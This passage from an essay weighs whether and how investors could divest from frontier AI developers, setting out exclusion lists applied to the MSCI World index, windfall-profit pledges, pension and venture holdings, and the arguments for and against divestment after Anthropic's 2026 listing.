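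The rule's main weakness is that no company can satisfy it alone. A developer that campaigns for limits is excluded along with one that campaigns against them, so neither gains anything from investors by changing its position. Excluding all five pesticide makers created a similar problem, since it left Birch no reason to treat its waste. The investor could reduce the problem by agreeing to buy a company's new bonds if the company publicly supports a specific bill and doesn't fund any campaign against it. The decision would then depend on conduct again, but it would reward the conduct most relevant to ending the race.

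Cutting funding to the whole industry could also make developers less safe. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that, when only a few companies are racing, giving them more resources can make them safer because they have enough for both speed and caution. An investor would do better to seek a rule that binds all developers than to rely on a lack of money to slow them down.

Developers could also reduce the danger by agreeing to share their profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extends the model by Armstrong and colleagues to teams that promise to give away part of any enormous profits. In the earlier example, three teams that knew nobody's capability faced a 67 per cent chance of disaster. If each pledged half its winnings to causes that the others mostly approved of, so that a rival's donations seemed only 20 per cent as bad as a disaster,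 the effective enmity would fall from 1 to 0.56 and the chance of disaster to 40 per cent. The pledge would take effect only if every team signed it, so no team would lose by signing first. Shareholders would be giving up part of their own profits, so supporting the pledge is a good test of whether an investor's objection to the race is sincere.

Shareholders who own stakes in every developer have a further reason to want such an agreement. Kemp and colleagues describe "universal owners", such as large pension funds, whose holdings cover most of the economy. Such a fund gains little when one developer beats another and would lose heavily in a catastrophe. It could press all the developers at once to support limits, which an investor who has sold their shares can't do. Founders with extra voting rights may ignore this pressure, and Amodei notes that some forms of coordination between companies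 are legally difficult without government support.

Investors who prefer to exclude the whole industry will have the most influence at Anthropic's and OpenAI's planned share sales, where they can refuse to buy until limits exist.

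## Which holdings an AI exclusion list would cover

Anthropic began trading on 19 November 2026 at a value of about $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). Investors who meant to refuse its shares have therefore already had to decide. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), passing the $75 billion that SpaceX raised in June. Many people will own Anthropic without having chosen it, because index funds buy whatever their index contains, so anyone who wants to exclude AI developers first has to check which ones their funds hold.

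### How investors come to own a frontier developer

Some AI developers are part of larger listed companies. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, and Meta trains its own models. xAI went public in June as part of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company (Parekh, *AI*, 2026), so investors can't buy shares in xAI without also buying into SpaceX's rocket and satellite businesses. The Sudan campaigners had to argue that PetroChina shared responsibility for its parent company's oil wells. Campaigners wouldn't need a similar argument for SpaceX, because its shareholders own xAI itself.

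OpenAI is still private. It was worth $852 billion when it filed confidentially for a public offering in June, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* (2026). It now expects to list in the first half of 2027 and is raising money from private investors in the meantime. In September it wanted $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that OpenAI now wants no more than $20 billion at $1.25 trillion because too few investors were interested.

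Business and Human Rights Centre's *Are pensioners funding the militarisation of AI?* mentions Microsoft's significant stake in OpenAI and the large minority stakes that Amazon and Google have in Anthropic. These three cloud companies are also suppliers, renting out the computers on which developers train and run their models.

Pension funds also have money in private developers. An analysis the centre worked on found that at least 182 pension funds had invested in companies developing AI it considers high-risk, mainly for its military uses. Its list of 32 companies, most of them private, includes Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek. Much of the money in such companies comes through venture capital funds, which pool money from many investors and choose the companies. A pension fund generally can't sell its share of a single company in such a fund, though it can stay out of the manager's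 next fund. It may also learn little about what it owns. The centre surveyed ten large venture capital funds and two start-up accelerators, and only one of the twelve said it checked for human rights problems before investing.

Developers also depend on debt to pay for data centres. ImpactAlpha's *Impact investors seek to assert human agency over the future of AI* cites a JPMorgan estimate that AI infrastructure will need $5 trillion of investment over five years, which would take $650 billion a year in revenue to justify. Companies borrow part of the $5 trillion. In one common arrangement, a separate company issues bonds to build a data centre and repays them from the rent that a developer or cloud company pays. A fund could sell its shares in every developer and still own those bonds, because a list of AI companies won't include the borrower. This gap is serious if AI resembles coal, where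 a study cited by Edmans and colleagues found that companies shrank when banks stopped lending to them.

### Three lists applied to one index

The MSCI World index shows how much of an ordinary portfolio each rule would remove. It covers large and medium-sized companies in 23 developed countries. According to MSCI (2026), its 1,248 companies were worth $89.6 trillion on 30 October, counting only freely tradable shares.

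The shortest list below contains only xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, the developers that got an F from the Future of Life Institute in July. The middle list has every frontier developer and any parent company that controls one. The longest adds the main suppliers of chips and cloud computing.

| Holding | Share of index | Lowest-rated developers | All developers and parents | Plus chip and cloud suppliers |
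|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX (xAI) | about 0.1% | Sell | Sell | Sell |
| Anthropic | about 0.1% | Keep | Sell | Sell |
| Alphabet (Google DeepMind) | 3.28% | Keep | Sell | Sell |
| Meta | 1.51% | Keep | Sell | Sell |
| Nvidia | 5.25% | Keep | Keep | Sell |
| Microsoft | 4.11% | Keep | Keep | Sell |
| Amazon | 2.60% | Keep | Keep | Sell |
| Broadcom | 1.64% | Keep | Keep | Sell |
| Micron, AMD, ASML and Oracle | about 2.7% | Keep | Keep | Sell |
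| **Share of index sold** | | **about 0.1%** | **about 5%** | **about 21%** |

A fund with $1 billion in the index would sell about $1 million of shares under the shortest list, $50 million under the middle one and $210 million under the longest.

Three of the figures are estimates. SpaceX was not among the ten largest holdings, so its weight was below 1.27 per cent. If the index counts only the $75 billion of shares that SpaceX sold in June, its weight is about 0.08 per cent at the offer price.

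Anthropic was due to join MSCI's indexes on 1 December, according to EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI's Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026). It had sold about 1.13 billion shares by then, including 147 million issued just after the main sale. At the late November price, those shares were worth about $104 billion, or 0.12 per cent of the index.

Lightyear's *iShares MSCI ACWI full holdings* gives the weights of the four smaller suppliers, which together made up 2.4 per cent of the fund in early November. The fund also invests in emerging markets, so large American companies weigh about an eighth more in MSCI World, which suggests a combined weight of 2.7 per cent there.

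The shortest list removes almost nothing because the worst-rated developers are hard to own. DeepSeek and Mistral are private, and xAI is part of a company whose shares mostly don't trade yet. Adding Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which each got a D-, makes no difference because MSCI World doesn't cover China. An investor could announce this policy and barely change the portfolio, much as Princeton did with coal.

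These weights will change as more shares become tradable. EconoTimes reports that up to 303 million restricted Anthropic shares could become eligible for sale on 15 December, and up to another 303 million on 5 January. If all of Anthropic's shares were tradable and the company were worth $1.5 trillion, it would make up about 1.6 per cent of the index, slightly more than Meta. Excluding SpaceX will probably cost more in a few years too.

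### Companies that could go on either list

Meta is the hardest company to decide on for the shortest exclusion list. It got a D+, just above the companies that failed or nearly failed. An investor who sells every developer graded below C- must also sell Meta, which raises the share of the index sold from 0.1 to 1.6 per cent. Nearly the whole effect of a targeted rule on the portfolio therefore depends on whether the rule covers Meta.

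Microsoft and Amazon are the disputed companies on the middle list. Neither controls OpenAI or Anthropic, so the table treats them as suppliers. But someone who refuses to own OpenAI directly may not want to own it through Microsoft either. Both companies also train their own models, though the Future of Life Institute didn't grade either company. Counting large part-owners as parents would raise the share sold from about 5 to nearly 12 per cent. A more moderate rule would sell a part-owner only if its stake in the AI company made up a large part of its own value, and Microsoft and Amazon might well be kept under that rule.

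Nvidia can plausibly claim to be just a supplier, since hospitals and weather forecasters use its chips too. But it also releases AI models, and it promised the White House, as the frontier developers did, to hire an outside auditor. Its chips probably contribute more to the AI race than the weakest developer on the list does. If blame grows with the size of the contribution, as Lepora and Goodin argue, it is odd to sell Meta and keep Nvidia.

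Once suppliers are on the list, it is hard to know where to stop. ASML makes machines for chipmakers, as do Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, which together made up another 0.75 per cent of the iShares fund. Equinix rents out space in data centres, and GE Vernova sells turbines to power stations that supply them. Broadcom and Micron also sell chips for phones. A threshold, such as half of revenue from AI data centres, would help, but not every company publishes that figure.

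Two investors with the same exclusion list could also sell quite different proportions of their portfolios, depending on which index they track. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, is not in MSCI World because MSCI counts Taiwan as an emerging market. It made up 1.79 per cent of the wider iShares fund in August, according to Trackinsight's *iShares MSCI ACWI ETF*.

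A revenue threshold works fairly well for coal but would give a perverse result for AI. If an investor excluded every company that earns at least 30 per cent of its revenue from frontier models, the rule would exclude Anthropic, and OpenAI once it goes public, because they sell little else. Alphabet and Meta would stay in the portfolio because they earn most of their revenue from advertising, and SpaceX would probably stay because of its rocket and satellite businesses. The investor would therefore exclude the two developers with the best safety grades and keep the owner of one with an F.

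### What investors have done so far

Most large investors who have taken up the subject seem more interested in engagement than in exclusion lists. *The Role of Investors in AI Governance* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, draws on 60 interviews and six roundtables with 62 institutional investors from 12 countries. The researchers asked what real-world aims and specific actions investors could pursue, and what would help them do so. Most roundtable participants worked in stewardship, the part of an investment firm that votes shares and talks to companies, so the study was always likely to focus on engagement and can't show how many investors would prefer to sell.

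The study also dealt mostly with listed shares, and it came out in April 2026, before SpaceX or Anthropic had gone public. At that time, a stewardship team could vote at Alphabet or Meta but not at the independent developers. Investors who own Anthropic shares can now write to the company as shareholders, although an index fund's manager usually votes for the fund's investors.

Three American foundations (Omidyar Network, the Ford Foundation and the Nathan Cummings Foundation) bought a combined $5 million stake in Anthropic in about 2024. ImpactAlpha reports that the stake's value had risen about 30-fold, to roughly $150 million, before the public sale, and that it mattered even more to the foundations for the insight it gave them into the industry.

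A better view is useful to foundations that pay for work on AI policy, but it does not amount to influence. A company raising tens of billions of dollars has little reason to fear losing an investor with $5 million. The gain also makes it harder for the foundations to sell in protest, because they would now give up a great deal of grant money. They may have more influence through other work. Omidyar's outgoing head, Mike Kubzansky, is setting up an investor network and a fund that will back companies in areas such as algorithm auditing and deepfake detection, and will call for regulation.

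Index funds buy shares in AI developers when those developers join the index they track. Anthropic will join the Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies on the Nasdaq exchange, on 21 December, under fast-track rules that SpaceX used earlier in the year (MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026)). According to Parekh, JPMorgan expects funds that track the index to want more than $12 billion of the shares. Parekh objects that these funds must buy whatever they think of the price. They will buy from existing shareholders, so the money won't reach Anthropic. But early investors may pay more for a new company's shares if they know that index funds will soon have to buy some, and to that extent index investors help finance the next developer to list.

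### Whether index investors have an excuse

People who fear an AI catastrophe argued during 2026 over whether they could keep their savings in index funds that hold AI companies. Those who saw nothing wrong with it said that their purchases were far too small to move a share price, and that a company that sold them shares would raise slightly less from other investors. They also said that higher returns would leave them more time and money for safety research or lobbying politicians. Some even wanted to own AI companies so that they could afford computing power for safety work when AI began to improve very quickly.

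Critics of investing in AI replied that a tiny share of an enormous harm can still be large, and that money is worthless to someone killed in an AI catastrophe. They thought one person's investment tends to attract other investors instead of replacing them. They also worried that investments by prominent people in AI safety might reassure the public that the danger can't be very serious. One defender of investing conceded that people with a lot of money in AI may talk themselves into opposing a pause, but thought they could avoid this by limiting how much they would lose in a crash.

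Someone with $100,000 in an MSCI World fund owns about $5,000 of the companies on the middle list, including $120 of Anthropic. Selling those shares won't slow any company down, but a million such investors own $5 billion between them, and each is responsible for a millionth of whatever the group does. The case for selling therefore depends on whether the group's money has any effect and how that compares with what each person would lose by selling, not on the size of one person's holding.

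The loss is small too. If the companies on the middle list had a very good year and beat the rest of the market by 10 percentage points, the investor who sold them would miss out on about $500. That is a poor excuse for keeping them, because $500 doesn't buy much safety research. The excuse is better for the longest list, where the same calculation gives about $2,100 a year, or for someone with millions in savings.

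Hoping to buy computing power at the critical moment is a more interesting argument, but it applies only to people who would spend the money that way. A written commitment to do so would make it more convincing.

### Whether divestment could matter at this scale

Anthropic's November share sale gave sceptics of divestment strong evidence. AP reported that it went ahead despite fears of an AI bubble and public anxiety that the technology threatens lives and livelihoods. Anthropic offered the shares at $83, and they opened at $111.50 and were still at about $95 that afternoon, so many buyers were evidently willing to pay more than the offer price. If ethical investors had refused 2 per cent of the shares, worth $1.6 billion, other buyers would almost certainly have taken them at the same price. Trading existing shares offers even less hope of affecting the company, because Berk and van Binsbergen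 think it has little effect on the cost of capital.

OpenAI's private round, by contrast, drew less demand than the company had expected, so it cut the amount it was seeking by a third and its target valuation by about a tenth. Investors who stay away can therefore make a difference when a developer is selling new shares and demand is already weak. Nothing suggests that these investors stayed away for ethical reasons, and the new target of $1.25 trillion is still far above OpenAI's valuation in June. Even so, refusals worth a few billion dollars would matter more to OpenAI now than they would have to Anthropic in November.

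People who defend divestment mostly make a political argument. They think an industry is easier to regulate when it is less popular and less profitable, so a public sale by a well-known university can help even if the share price doesn't move. Some concede that an individual who quietly sells existing shares achieves almost nothing, and think divestment should come mainly from large endowments and funds that supply new capital. They also think campaigners lose credibility if they warn that a product could kill everyone while promoting or profiting from it.

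Sceptics accept that unpopular industries are easier to regulate, but they doubt that divestment would add much. AI companies sell some of the fastest-growing products ever, and people find them useful at work. They would rather safety groups spent their limited time on something else. This objection seems right for a campaign that would take years of staff time, but less so for a foundation that can change its own investments at one board meeting.

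The sceptics' reasoning counts most heavily against the longest list. A fund that gave up a fifth of the index would take on a lot of financial risk and, they think, have almost no effect on share prices. They would usually keep the shares and vote them. If they wanted a list at all, they would choose the shortest, because it costs almost nothing and lets the investor tell each company what to fix. But it would put little pressure on SpaceX, which has just raised $75 billion and won't build a safety team to please holders of a tiny fraction of its shares.

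The middle list makes the most political sense. Dropping Alphabet, Meta, SpaceX and Anthropic together would show legislators that the objection is to the AI race, and a university or a church might accept excluding 5 per cent of the index. Adding suppliers would make the message less clear, since most people think of Amazon as a shop. It would also drive away many of the well-known institutions that would draw attention to the campaign. The longest list would be more useful to a campaign for a legal limit on computing power, because such a law would restrict Nvidia's chips.

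Investors who mainly want to avoid complicity don't need to show that divestment affects share prices. If they object to the AI race, they should start with the middle list, then decide how much ownership, or how large a contribution, makes Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia complicit in it. They should also check their bonds and venture capital funds, where buying is more likely to put new money into AI.
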